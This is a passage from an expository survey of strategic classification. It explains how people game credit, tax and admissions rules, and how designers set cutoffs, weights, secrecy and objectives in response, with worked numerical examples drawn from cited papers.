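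The size of that loss depends on invented figures, but Jagadeesan and colleagues have a more general result. They consider all models in which nobody spends more on gaming than a favourable result is worth, and nobody loses a favourable result because the cutoff falls. Among these, the perfect-response model gives the highest cutoff and therefore the highest social burden, so it is a poor default for a designer who is unsure how people will respond. Milli and colleagues suggest starting from the unadjusted cutoff and raising it gradually as people learn to game the rule. Such learning takes time, and they mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

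*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) starts from the model in which people respond perfectly to a classifier and proposes a more behaviourally realistic version.

### Hiding the rule

An institution might prefer to keep its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would last, because rules leak and outsiders can learn a lot from who gets accepted. In Germany, for example, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score. People therefore tend to respond to a partly hidden rule by guessing what it is.

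In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study a designer who adjusts the rule to account for gaming but keeps it hidden. They define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself.

If applicants are slightly wrong about the cutoff, the lender's accuracy can fall sharply. Suppose the lender's secret cutoff is 640 and applicants believe it is 630. Those who start between 600 and 630 raise their scores only to 630, and those between 630 and 640 think they already pass. The lender rejects all 200 of them although they are qualified, and accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. If applicants believe the cutoff is 650, accuracy falls only to 95%, because the 50 qualified applicants between 600 and 610 give up. Some of those who succeed raise their scores more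 than they needed to.

With an unadjusted cutoff of 600, the same mistakes would help the lender. If applicants aimed for 590, no unqualified applicant would pass and accuracy would be 100%. Ghalme and colleagues confirm that a designer who ignores gaming and hides the rule can do better than one who publishes the best adjusted rule. Secrecy and a raised cutoff each protect against gaming, but they work badly together because the raised cutoff relies on qualified people knowing how far to move.

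Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a US peer-to-peer lender, to estimate how much hiding the rule increases classification error. They simulated applicants who inferred the rule from a sample of other people's applications and results. Hiding the rule increased the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few cases, and still by about 4 when each saw 4,096. When applicants had little information, roughly half of the qualified ones who would have got a loan under a published rule missed out. One simulated applicant would have passed without any change, but most of their contacts had been rejected, and they drew the wrong conclusion from those cases and changed their application into one that failed.

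Secrecy therefore favours people who know many other applicants. The figures illustrate the mechanism but do not forecast results for any lender, because the responses were simulated and the "qualified" label was based on Prosper's risk rating, not repayment.

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, study a related case where the designer must also satisfy a fairness constraint, such as equal acceptance rates across groups. Publishing the constraint can help an advantaged group game it, while hiding it lowers the acceptance of qualified people and raises what they spend. They propose publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies. In their experiments, this gave smaller gaps between groups and accepted more qualified people than either full disclosure or full secrecy. But people in this model apply repeatedly and eventually work out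 the true constraint, so the secrecy only delays gaming, and the method offers less to someone who applies only once, for example for a mortgage.

The field has no standard model of partly informed people. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) finds that most work still assumes people know the rule fully and respond to it perfectly, and calls the assumption of full knowledge far from the truth. A designer should therefore test an adjusted cutoff against several plausible errors in what people believe, as in the loan example, before deciding whether to announce or hide it.

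### Steering effort toward improvement

The discussion so far has assumed that raising applicants' scores does not make them more likely to repay. If applicants raised their scores by paying off debts, some might become better borrowers, and the cost might be worth imposing on them. A rule that applicants could not influence would prevent gaming, but it would also give them no reason to improve.

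In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a designer who sees only the results of people's effort can steer them toward the right kind of effort. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. A student with limited time can cheat on the test, copy the homework or study. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

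Cheating raises the test score fastest, and copying raises the homework score fastest. If the test counts for the whole grade, the student cheats. If the two count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. With constant returns to effort, studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade. The teacher can therefore encourage studying by adjusting the weights, without making cheating harder or detecting it.

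Sometimes no choice of weights can make studying the best option. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, a student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, get the same two scores and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. More complicated rules that reward higher scores would fail too. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If people cannot get the same scores with less total effort by replacing the desired activity, a weighted sum of the features is enough to encourage it, and the designer can compute the weights efficiently. Otherwise, the designer can change how much effort gaming takes relative to honest work, or add a feature that honest work raises and gaming does not.

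A tax authority could use the same idea. A trader can make the accounts look consistent or make the bank deposits look plausible, but honest record-keeping improves both at once. A score that balances the two may therefore encourage honesty even if each is easy to fake separately.

### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the designer knows which kinds of effort are worth encouraging. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) show that this is a strong assumption, using the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better engineers, in which case the company's rule encourages improvement. Or good engineers might simply contribute more, in which case extra contributions raise an applicant's rating but not their skill.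 The company could see the same correlation in its data either way.

They define the improvement a rule causes as the average value of y after people respond minus the average before. If the difference is not positive, they say the rule encourages gaming. The improvement is a causal effect, like the effect of a drug on the people who take it, and the correlation between features and y does not determine it.

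Miller and colleagues prove that a method that could always find a rule with good incentives would also reveal which way causation runs. Suppose contributions and skill are related, skill is the target, and people can change only their contributions. A rule that improves skill exists if contributions cause skill, under a mild assumption, and cannot exist if skill causes contributions. The method's success or failure in finding a rule would therefore reveal the direction of causation. Existing data alone cannot generally settle that direction, so no analysis of such data can always produce good incentives. Miller and colleagues stress that the task is still possible. The company could run an experiment, such as paying a random group of engineers to contribute and testing everyone's skill later.

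A rule need not use only causal features. A coding test does not make anyone a better engineer, but selecting on it will improve skill if the easiest way to do well is to learn to program rather than to buy the answers. The designer therefore has to know how difficult each response is as well as what effect it has. A causal feature can also be easy to fake once it becomes a number in a database. Even if real contributions build skill, an applicant can raise the count with a hundred trivial ones.

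Later work designs the rule with these effects in mind. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a learning algorithm that accounts for changes in y as well as in the features. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) examines cases where people know only part of the rule or of the causal relationships. It also finds that rules encouraging the right effort can be hard to compute even when people know both fully.

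In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) argue that earlier research showed the limits of relying on the design of a single classifier, because people game a classifier whenever that is easier than improving. They instead model a series of classifiers of increasing difficulty and reward, as in a career with several promotions. At each level, people choose between gaming and improvement, and the classifier can abstain when its confidence is low.

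Causal features can also help with accuracy. When people change a feature that affects y, y changes too, so the relationship the designer learned can still hold, unlike the one between y and a merely correlated feature. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that an institution that uses causal features can predict well after people adapt, and that its interests then align with theirs. But correlated features often carry predictive information that the causal ones lack. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) cites a result by Góis and colleagues that dropping correlated features can lose that information, while keeping them can make predictions worse once people manipulate them. A designer can also keep a correlated feature but give it less weight.

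## Deciding how much weight to give data people can manipulate

How much to reduce the weight on manipulable data depends on how that weight changes the data. A lender that relies heavily on a score gives borrowers a strong reason to inflate it, and an inflated score is less informative. Frankel and Kartik (2021) conclude in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that a designer who cares only about accuracy should commit to using manipulable data less than the data seem to justify. Their rule gives each person a graded result, such as a credit limit, that changes linearly with the signal instead of jumping at a cutoff.

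### Natural action and gaming ability

In the model, people differ in two ways. Someone's *natural action*, n, is the signal they would send if nothing depended on it, and the designer wants to know it. Their *gaming ability*, g, is how much they raise the signal for a given incentive. For a website, n might be its real relevance to a search, and g its owner's skill at search engine optimisation.

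Suppose a lender sets each borrower's credit limit at w times the signal, plus a constant. Raising the signal by an amount b gains the borrower w × b and costs b² ÷ 2g, so each further step costs more than the last. The borrower does best by choosing b = w × g, and the lender sees

s = n + w × g.

If the lender gives the signal zero weight, the signal equals the borrower's natural action, but the lender is ignoring it. As the weight rises, more of the variation in the signal comes from gaming ability. Of two borrowers with the same score, one may be a creditworthy customer who did nothing to raise it and the other a weaker one who knew how to.

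The lender's loss is the average squared gap between the limit it sets and the limit the natural action would justify. Frankel and Kartik split this loss into two parts. Lost information is the error that remains when the lender fits the best straight line to the signals it receives. Misallocation is the additional error from using a different line. Refitting can remove all the misallocation, but the lost information depends on the weight the borrowers responded to.

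### Four weights compared

Let n and g be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model's manipulability parameter, which scales everyone's gaming up or down, also be 1. The zero means are harmless, because the lender can cancel any average inflation by lowering the constant. Its error for one borrower is

w(n + wg) − n = w²g − (1 − w)n,

and the average of the squared error is

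loss = (1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term falls as the lender relies more on the natural action, and the second is the noise that gaming adds. A regression of n on the resulting signals gives a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + w²). The table shows this weight next to the one the lender used.

| Lender's policy | Weight used | Weight from regression | Lost information | Misallocation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
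| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best commitment | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Refit until stable | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Trust the old data | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A lender who studied borrowers before the score mattered would find that the signal equals the natural action, and would choose a weight of 1. Once borrowers respond, that lender does no better than one who gives everybody the same limit. If it refits each year, the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.8, and then swings in ever smaller steps around 0.68, where the weight and the regression agree. (The 0.5 of the first refit gives a loss of 0.31, slightly better than the weight it finally settles on.)

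The best commitment minimises the loss formula. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2w³ + w = 1, so w is about 0.59. This is below the stable weight because misallocation is at its minimum, zero, at the stable weight, so a small cut from there adds very little misallocation while reducing lost information. Cutting the weight by 0.01, for example, reduces lost information by about 0.006 and adds only 0.0004 of misallocation. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best commitment is below every positive stable weight, whatever the correlation between natural action and gaming ability.

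In this example, reacting to gaming at all brings most of the improvement, cutting the loss from 1 to 0.32. Commitment removes only 9% of the remaining loss, but it also cuts borrowers' spending on gaming by a quarter, because that spending rises with the square of the weight. If the stakes were twice as high, borrowers would game twice as much at any given weight, the stable weight would be 0.50, and the best committed weight would be 0.42. With no correlation, the committed weight never falls below about 79% of the stable weight, however easy manipulation becomes.

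Committing to a rule can matter far more when the people best at gaming the data are those who would score lowest without gaming, as when unscrupulous sellers both cut corners and buy fake reviews. Frankel and Kartik describe a limiting case in which the stable rule is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfectly accurate.

The advice reverses if the designer also wants to measure gaming ability. A college may value skill at preparing for tests because it helps in later courses. With the figures above, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to match, the college should weight the test more heavily than refitting would. A designer who values the effort itself may also want a higher weight.

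### Why the commitment is hard to keep

Once borrowers have responded to a weight of 0.59, the lender can reduce that year's loss from 0.29 to 0.26 by switching to 0.74. But if borrowers come to expect 0.74, the loss rises to 0.37. Like the tax authority with its fixed cutoff, the lender has to forgo that reduction every year, and borrowers have to believe that it will.

A lender with many competitors faces a further problem because putting less weight on the score does not change what borrowers do. Suppose the rest of the market uses a weight of 0.68 and borrowers inflate their scores accordingly. A single lender that uses 0.59 receives the same inflated scores as its competitors but uses them less well, for a loss of 0.33 instead of 0.32. Frankel and Kartik therefore also read the stable weight as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, in which case a flatter rule would need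 government intervention or collusion. They extend the argument to colleges that use admission tests, and suggest that more competition between colleges would make admissions less accurate.

*Performative Power* (2022) draws the same distinction for firms in general, between fitting a model to historical data and steering people toward behaviour that is easier to predict. A firm can steer only if its own model changes people's behaviour. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), competition between two firms removes this power entirely if their services are perfect substitutes. Few lenders are perfect substitutes, so many probably keep some influence, but a small lender should not expect to recover the cost of a flatter rule.

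### When gaming loses no information

Gaming causes a loss in Frankel and Kartik's model only because people differ in their ability to game. If every borrower inflated the score by 20 points, the lender could subtract 20 and recover every natural action. Similarly, raising the cutoff worked in the earlier loan example because every applicant could increase their score by the same amount.

The signal also stays informative if people differ only in the target and those with more of it can raise the signal more easily. People with different levels of the target can then settle on different signals, from which the designer can work out the target. But a signal can lose information even when people are equally able to manipulate it. If many students reach a test's maximum mark, the college cannot tell them apart, even if they all prepared equally well.

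*Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) shows how a lender could exploit the case in which everyone inflates equally. In one version of the model, borrowers can inflate a figure by a fixed amount, and the private cost of doing so varies between them. Accuracy suffers most when some inflate and others don't. If the true figure predicts repayment only weakly, the lender should give the reported figure less weight so that few borrowers inflate it. If the true figure predicts repayment strongly, the lender should give the reported figure more weight than it would with unmanipulated data, so that everyone inflates, and then lower the constant in its rule. At the extreme, this restores the accuracy the lender would have had without manipulation. But every borrower then bears the cost of inflating a figure that the lender discounts, and the paper's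 accuracy measure doesn't include that cost.

In the other version, borrowers choose how much to inflate, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. The best commitment is then almost identical to the stable model. This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik, because all borrowers in the calculation have the same cost of manipulation and their inflated figures still track the true ones closely. A designer should therefore, before giving up accuracy on this year's data, find out how much gaming varies between people, which matters much more than the average amount.

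### Penalties as a defence against gaming

Statisticians have standard ways of shrinking weights. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the fitting error that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and lasso adds one proportional to the sum of their absolute values. These penalties are usually used to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the cost of manipulation can also justify them.

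Suppose a statistician publishes weights fitted to clean data, and people can then change a feature by an amount a with effort c × a² ÷ 2. They will change a feature with weight w by w ÷ c, which raises their prediction by w² ÷ c. Across all features, the prediction rises by the sum of the squared weights divided by c, and ridge regression penalises this same quantity. If c is 1 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, every prediction is too high by 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Halving both weights would cut that to 0.10.

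Lasso corresponds to effort that rises extremely steeply with the size of a change. In the limit, people can change a feature by up to one unit with almost no effort, but larger changes are prohibitively hard. They then change every feature that carries weight by about one unit, which raises predictions by the sum of the absolute weights.

Modelers usually choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, a series of held-out tests within the training data. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that these tests don't detect the inflation, because nobody has manipulated the training data.

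A heavier penalty is also a crude remedy here. Every prediction in the example is too high by 0.40, so the statistician can keep the weights and subtract 0.40 from the constant. The corrected model predicts as well from manipulated data as the original did from clean data. This works because everyone faces the same known cost of manipulation, so it loses no information.

Ridge and lasso are less suitable when the difficulty of manipulating a figure depends on the percentage change. A large company may be able to overstate its revenue by $1 million as easily as a small one can by $10,000. How much this inflates a prediction then depends on the company's true revenue as well as the weight on revenue, whereas the standard penalties depend only on the weights. Because the inflation varies between companies, changing the constant can't correct it, and the statistician has to reduce the weight.

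If the clean data give a weight of w, Hennessy and Goodhart's corrected weight v solves, for squared costs,

v + v² ÷ c = w.

With c = 1 and w = 0.75, the corrected weight is 0.5. Each company responds to that weight by overstating its revenue by 50%, so the effective weight on its true revenue is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, the original value. The equation does not always have a solution. When a feature counts against people, a more negative weight makes them reduce the feature further, and if the effect in the clean data is strong enough, no published weight can reproduce it.

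Both corrections follow from one general procedure. The statistician picks a candidate set of weights and works out what features each person in the clean training data would have submitted when facing those weights. The statistician then measures the error of those weights on the imputed features, repeats this for other candidate sets, and chooses the set with the lowest error. In Frankel and Kartik's example, this procedure would give a weight of 0.59 if the statistician knew how gaming ability was distributed, because it evaluates each weight on the data that weight would produce.

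The procedure depends on the costs of manipulation, which designers cannot learn from clean data, so Björkegren and colleagues measured them in an experiment in Kenya. If the designer's cost estimates are wrong, the corrections will be wrong too. For example, subtracting 0.40 when people have inflated their predictions by only 0.10 would make every prediction 0.30 too low.

Even with perfect corrections, people have to manipulate their data just to get an accurate prediction, as qualified applicants did when the loan cutoff was raised. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about prediction chooses a smaller ridge penalty than a planner who also counts the burden this puts on people.

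Averaging several models also reduces the effort people put into manipulation. Suppose one model puts a weight of 0.6 on one feature, and another puts 0.6 on a different feature. Their average puts 0.3 on each. If the effort needed to change a feature grows with the square of the change, people put half as much effort into manipulating the average as into manipulating either model alone.

### Scores built from several features

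Most real scores combine features that differ in how easily people can manipulate them. Frankel and Kartik suggest that if the length of someone's credit history is harder to manipulate than the share of available credit they use, a credit score should put relatively more weight on the history. A borrower can lower that share by spreading the same spending over more cards, without becoming any less likely to default.

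*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) works out how to weight features when one company makes the score and another uses it. This arrangement eases the commitment problem. A lender that sees every feature will use each one as fully as the latest data justify, but if it sees only the combined score, it cannot separate the features and so cannot restore weight that the score-maker has deliberately reduced. Ball has in mind the US company FICO, which he says had a 90% share of its market.

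The lender can still rescale the score, so if the score-maker reduced every weight, the lender would react more strongly to the score. To prevent this, the score has to be right on average, which means that a score-maker who gives some features less weight than a regression would must give others more. Hiding a single feature behind a linear score therefore achieves nothing.

In Ball's main example, two features measure a borrower's quality, each with an independent error as variable as quality itself. Let gaming ability vary twice as much, in standard deviations, on the second feature as on the first. Solving his equations gives these weights and losses:

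| | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lender sees both features and refits | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender commits to its own rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

In this example, the lender gets almost all the available benefit by refitting. Gaming adds 0.044 to the loss, and even full commitment recovers only about 0.002 of that. Ball proves that the order of the losses holds in general, and that a score-maker can nearly always improve on full disclosure when there are several features. But the improvement can be too small to justify a large effort, as it is here. The example also assumes, as Ball does, that gaming ability is unrelated to quality, which excludes the cases where Frankel and Kartik found the largest gains.

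Ball also compares the weights the score-maker should use with those a regression would give. When the errors in different features are unrelated, the score-maker should most reduce the weights on features where gaming ability varies most and, less obviously, on those that measure quality most precisely. A precise feature attracts a lot of gaming because it gets a high weight. Even after this reduction, it may still have the highest weight in the score.

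In Ball's model with unrelated errors, every feature keeps some weight, and Frankel and Kartik's loss formula shows why. At a weight of 0.1, using the signal reduces the loss by 0.19, while gaming adds only 0.0001. Even so, institutions often drop a feature altogether. *Strategic Feature Selection* treats dropping features and ridge regression as two coarse tools for designers working with existing prediction systems, and finds that combining them can achieve more than either alone. A single ridge penalty cannot target the one feature that people find easy to fake, so a designer who can't set each weight separately may do better to drop that feature and apply a lighter penalty to the rest.

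## Choosing the objective when behaviour itself responds

A lower weight or a higher cutoff limits the damage that gaming does to a signal. But a rule also affects how many people comply, so a designer judged on accuracy can raise it either by sorting people better or by making the population easier to sort. The population is easiest to sort when nearly everyone complies or nearly everyone does not.

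The second way may not appear in a model limited to rules that reward high scores. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that when people can truly improve by raising a feature, the most accurate cutoff lies between the one for people who don't respond and the higher one for people who only game. In the earlier loan example, that range would run from 600 to 640. The paper compares only rules that accept people above a cutoff. Penn allows any rule and finds that the most accurate one sometimes rewards the people who look worst.

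### How a rule determines the base rate

In the model, the designer commits to a rule before people choose whether to comply. Let F(x) be the share of people whose cost of complying is x or less. This cost can be negative, as it is for a taxpayer who would feel bad enough about lying to report honestly without any incentive. The signal s has density g₁(s) among those who comply and g₀(s) among those who don't. The ratio g₁(s) ÷ g₀(s) rises with s, so a higher signal is stronger evidence of compliance.

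A rule gives each possible signal some probability of the favourable result. As before, people comply when their cost is no more than the incentive, so

base rate = F(r × (TPR − FPR)).

Two rules with the same gap between TPR and FPR therefore produce the same base rate, however different they look.

A negative threshold rule rewards only signals below a cutoff. People who comply then get the reward less often than people who don't, so the gap between their reward rates is negative. As a result, some people who would have complied with no incentive at all no longer do.

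### A case where rewarding the worst signals is most accurate

In Penn's example, the stakes are 5, and costs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.75 and variance 1. As in the tax example, the signal has standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 for people who comply and 0 for people who don't. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | TPR | FPR | Incentive | Share who comply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
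| Penalise everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 23% | 77.3% |
| Reward signals above −0.1 | 86% | 54% | 1.62 | 81% | 78.7% |
| Reward signals above 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1.91 | 88% | 69.1% |
| Reward signals below −1.4 | 0.8% | 8% | −0.36 | 13% | 79.8% |

The second rule is the most accurate positive cutoff, the third produces the most compliance, and the last is the most accurate rule of any kind. Penn gives the last rule's accuracy as 80.1%, calculated from rounded intermediate figures. A tax authority that used this rule would announce penalties for everybody except those with the most suspicious returns.

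This works because it lowers the share of taxpayers who comply to 13.3%, from 22.7% when everyone is penalised. If compliance stayed at 13.3% and the authority penalised everyone, its accuracy would be 86.7%, because it would be wrong only about the honest. But to discourage honesty it has to reward some dishonest taxpayers, which lowers accuracy by 7.0 points. Rewarding the few honest taxpayers whose returns look terrible adds back 0.1 points. The resulting accuracy is 79.8%, and over 98% of the people rewarded are dishonest.

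The negative cutoff is 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the best positive one, while compliance differs by 68 points. In a test on 1,000 people, an accuracy figure near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the designer could easily pick either rule by chance. In a similar example from Penn and Patty, with stakes of 4 and costs that average 0.5 and vary half as much, the negative cutoff is more accurate, at 87% versus 85%, but compliance is 7% under the negative cutoff and 91% under the positive one.

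### Why the best rule has a single cutoff

Penn proves that no rule can be more accurate than the better of the two kinds of cutoff. She starts from an arbitrary rule and looks for a cutoff with the same gap between TPR and FPR, which therefore produces the same base rate.

In the example, a gap of 32 points produces 81% compliance. Two positive cutoffs have this gap, −0.1 and 1.1, one on each side of the point where g₁ and g₀ are equal. Many other rules have it too. For instance, the designer could apply a cutoff of 0.5 to 85% of people and reward the other 15% without looking at their signals. Since the gap is fixed, moving from one of these rules to another changes TPR and FPR by the same amount.

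When 81% of people comply, raising both rates by one point adds 0.81 points of correct results among those who comply and 0.19 points of errors among the rest. Among rules with this gap, the most generous is therefore the most accurate. That rule is the cutoff of −0.1, which penalises only the signals that are the strongest evidence of noncompliance and so needs the fewest penalties to create the gap. Its accuracy is 79%, compared with 71% for the partly random rule and 54% for the cutoff of 1.1.

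If fewer than half of the people comply, the strictest rule, which has the higher cutoff, is the most accurate. The same reasoning applies when the gap is negative, so the designer only has to compare the best positive cutoff with the best negative one.

Which of them does better depends on how accuracy changes with compliance. The designer's chance of classifying someone correctly is TPR if they comply and 1 − FPR if they don't. At the cutoff of −0.1, these chances are 86% and 46%, so each additional person who complies raises accuracy. Under the negative rule, they are 0.8% and 92%, so each person who stops complying raises it.

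Penn and Patty extend the result to designers who attach any values to the four cells of the confusion matrix, and to those who can reward only a limited share of people. Their proof looks at one narrow band of signals at a time. At the best rule, the value of rewarding people in a band, including the effect on behaviour, is proportional to

k₁ × g₁(s) − k₀ × g₀(s),

where k₁ and k₀ are the same for every band. Because g₁ ÷ g₀ rises steadily, this expression changes sign at most once, so the designer should reward everything on one side of a single cutoff. If k₁ and k₀ are both negative, that is the low side.

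When the signal is cruder, an algorithm designed for accuracy may also reward people at random to influence their behaviour, according to *Classification algorithms and social outcomes* (Penn and Patty, 2025). The signal in that paper has only two values, so the designer cannot adjust the incentive by moving a cutoff slightly, but can adjust it by randomising.

### Maximising compliance instead

The designer could aim for compliance directly. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, study a court that wants to minimise crime and commits to a rule for convicting people on noisy evidence. People commit a crime if they expect to gain more from it, after allowing for the risk of punishment, than from staying within the law.

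Compliance is highest when the gap between TPR and FPR is widest. Rewarding a signal widens the gap whenever that signal is more common among people who comply, so the best cutoff is the point where g₁ and g₀ are equal, which is 0.5 in Penn's example. The tax authority in the first example, which has the same signal and stakes of $10,000, would increase the incentive to comply from about $3,400 to $3,800 by moving its cutoff from 0 to 0.5.

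This cutoff does not depend on the costs, the stakes or the base rate, so the designer needs to know only how the signal behaves for each kind of person. In ordinary classification, leaving out the base rate would be a mistake, because a return with a middling score is more likely to be honest if most taxpayers are honest. But Jung and colleagues point out that no individual controls the base rate. Using it improves the guess about each person but weakens the link between what that person does and how the court treats them. Jung and colleagues also find that much the same holds if a court sees evidence only on people whom the police choose to inspect.

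Maximising compliance leads to more errors. In Penn's example, the cutoff of 0.5 penalises 31% of the people who comply. These wrongly penalised people make up 27% of the whole population, compared with 11% at the cutoff of −0.1. The higher cutoff raises compliance by 7 percentage points but wrongly penalises an additional 16% of the population. A designer who thinks wrongful penalties matter should not regard the compliance-maximising rule as ideal either.

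Patty and Penn (2025) prove in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance* that maximising accuracy and maximising compliance almost never lead to the same rule. Because compliance peaks at the compliance-maximising cutoff, a small change from that cutoff has almost no effect on behaviour, but it still affects accuracy directly. Lowering the cutoff slightly newly rewards equal shares of the people who comply and the people who don't, since g₁ = g₀ there. If more than half of the population complies, most of the newly rewarded people are compliers, so accuracy rises. If fewer than half comply, raising the cutoff improves accuracy instead. In the example, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 raises accuracy from 69.1% to 71.7% and lowers compliance by only 0.2 points.

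The rules can therefore coincide only if exactly half of the people comply at that cutoff. Patty and Penn show that cost distributions with this property are vanishingly rare, in a sense that extends "probability zero" to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The condition is also not sufficient. In the example, half would comply if the average cost were 1.91. A cutoff of 0.5 would then still be 69% accurate, but penalising everyone would be 97% accurate, because hardly anyone would comply without an incentive.

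The theorem would hold even if the two rules differed only in the third decimal place. A designer who wants to know whether the conflict matters therefore has to calculate the loss on each side, as in the table.

Changing the stakes can ease the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* lets the designer set the stakes, which changes the base rate without changing the error rates. If the stakes in Penn's example rose from 5 to 5.9, the cutoff of −0.1 would produce the same 88% compliance as the cutoff of 0.5 does at the current stakes, and accuracy would be 81%. The most accurate rule at those higher stakes is a positive cutoff. But people who are wrongly penalised would lose more, and the law may limit the size of the penalty.

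### Objectives that prevent the reversal

Penn and Patty identify which objectives can never make a negative cutoff the best choice. Write TP, FN, FP and TN for the value the designer places on each person in the corresponding cell of the confusion matrix. As before, "positive" means the favourable result, so FN is the value of penalising someone who complied. The conditions are:

- TP ≥ FP
- FN ≥ TN
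- TP ≥ FN or TN ≥ FP

Under the first, the designer would rather reward someone who complied than someone who didn't. The second is the same comparison for people who are penalised. Under the third, the designer prefers the correct decision for people who complied, people who didn't, or both.

Penn and Patty's commentary states the third condition with "and" instead of "or", but the theorem and its proof need only "or". If the designer prefers the correct decision for both kinds of people, the conditions rank the cells TP, FN, TN, FP, from best to worst. Anyone who complies is then worth at least as much to the designer as anyone who doesn't, so the designer gains nothing by discouraging compliance. If the designer prefers the correct decision for only one kind, the same decision is best for everybody, and giving it to everybody is better than any negative cutoff. For each condition, Penn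 and Patty also give an example where it alone fails and a negative cutoff is best, so none of the three can be dropped.

Accuracy scores true positives and true negatives as 1, and false positives and false negatives as 0. It meets the first and third conditions but violates the second, because it counts penalising someone who didn't comply as a success and penalising someone who did as a failure. A designer who is maximising accuracy and expects to penalise most people will therefore want them not to comply.

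Penn and Patty instead propose an objective based on precision, the share of rewarded people who complied. The designer chooses a standard p, then scores each rewarded person 1 − p if they complied and −p if they didn't. Penalised people score 0. The total is positive only if precision is above p. This objective meets all three conditions.

With p = ½, it is closely related to accuracy, which can be written as

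accuracy = share rewarded correctly − share rewarded wrongly + share who don't comply.

The first two terms are twice the precision objective. If the population is fixed, the last term is a constant, so the two objectives rank every rule in the same order, and a designer working only with historical data would see no reason to prefer either. If behaviour responds, the last term gives the designer credit for every person who doesn't comply. Switching to the precision objective removes that credit.

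In Penn's example, the best cutoff for p = ½ is about 0.13, which produces 85% compliance and 77% accuracy. Compared with the most accurate positive cutoff, it lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and raises compliance by more than 4. For p = 0.9, the best cutoff is about 0.55, close to the one that maximises compliance.

A designer who maximised precision itself would instead keep raising the cutoff until almost nobody got the reward, and compliance would fall back to 23%.

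A simpler safeguard is to forbid negative cutoffs. Penn defines *score monotonicity* as requiring that someone more likely to have complied, given the evidence, be at least as likely to get the favourable result. Penn notes that a court could see a violation as arbitrary discrimination, so some designers will need to meet this requirement anyway. In the example, the most accurate rule that meets it would be the cutoff of −0.1.

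But monotonicity doesn't remove the credit for noncompliance. Suppose the average cost were 1 instead of 0.75. Penalising everyone would then be 84% accurate, and the best cutoff near 0 only 76%. Penalising everyone satisfies monotonicity but gives people no incentive to comply. Penn and Patty's three conditions don't always exclude it either, since a designer who values penalties for their own sake can meet all three. The precision objective does exclude it here, because that objective gives no credit for penalties and a high enough cutoff always achieves the required precision.

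### Cheating and rules with two cutoffs

These results assume that people either comply or don't. Penn and Patty also consider cheating, the third action described earlier, which improves the signal for a fraction of the effort of complying. The value of rewarding a band of signals then depends on three densities instead of two. If the signals are normal with equal variances, or belong to certain other common families, this value can change sign twice, so the best rule may reward only a middle band of signals, or everything except a middle band.

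In one of their examples, the stakes are 3, costs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and cheating costs 40% of what complying does. Signals average 2 for people who comply, 1.75 for people who cheat and 0 for people who do neither. The most accurate single cutoff is 1.11.

| Rule | Comply | Cheat | Do neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signals above 1.11 | 65% | 35% | almost none | 61.7% |
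| Penalise only signals from −0.04 to 1.28 | 63% | 21% | 16% | 62.1% |

Under the second rule, someone who does nothing gets the reward 58% of the time, up from 13%, so cheating is less worthwhile. People who do nothing are easier to recognise than people who cheat, so accuracy rises, but only by 0.4 points. The people who stop cheating don't start complying, and a few others stop complying. A tax authority using this rule would have to explain why it forgives the worst returns but penalises mediocre ones.

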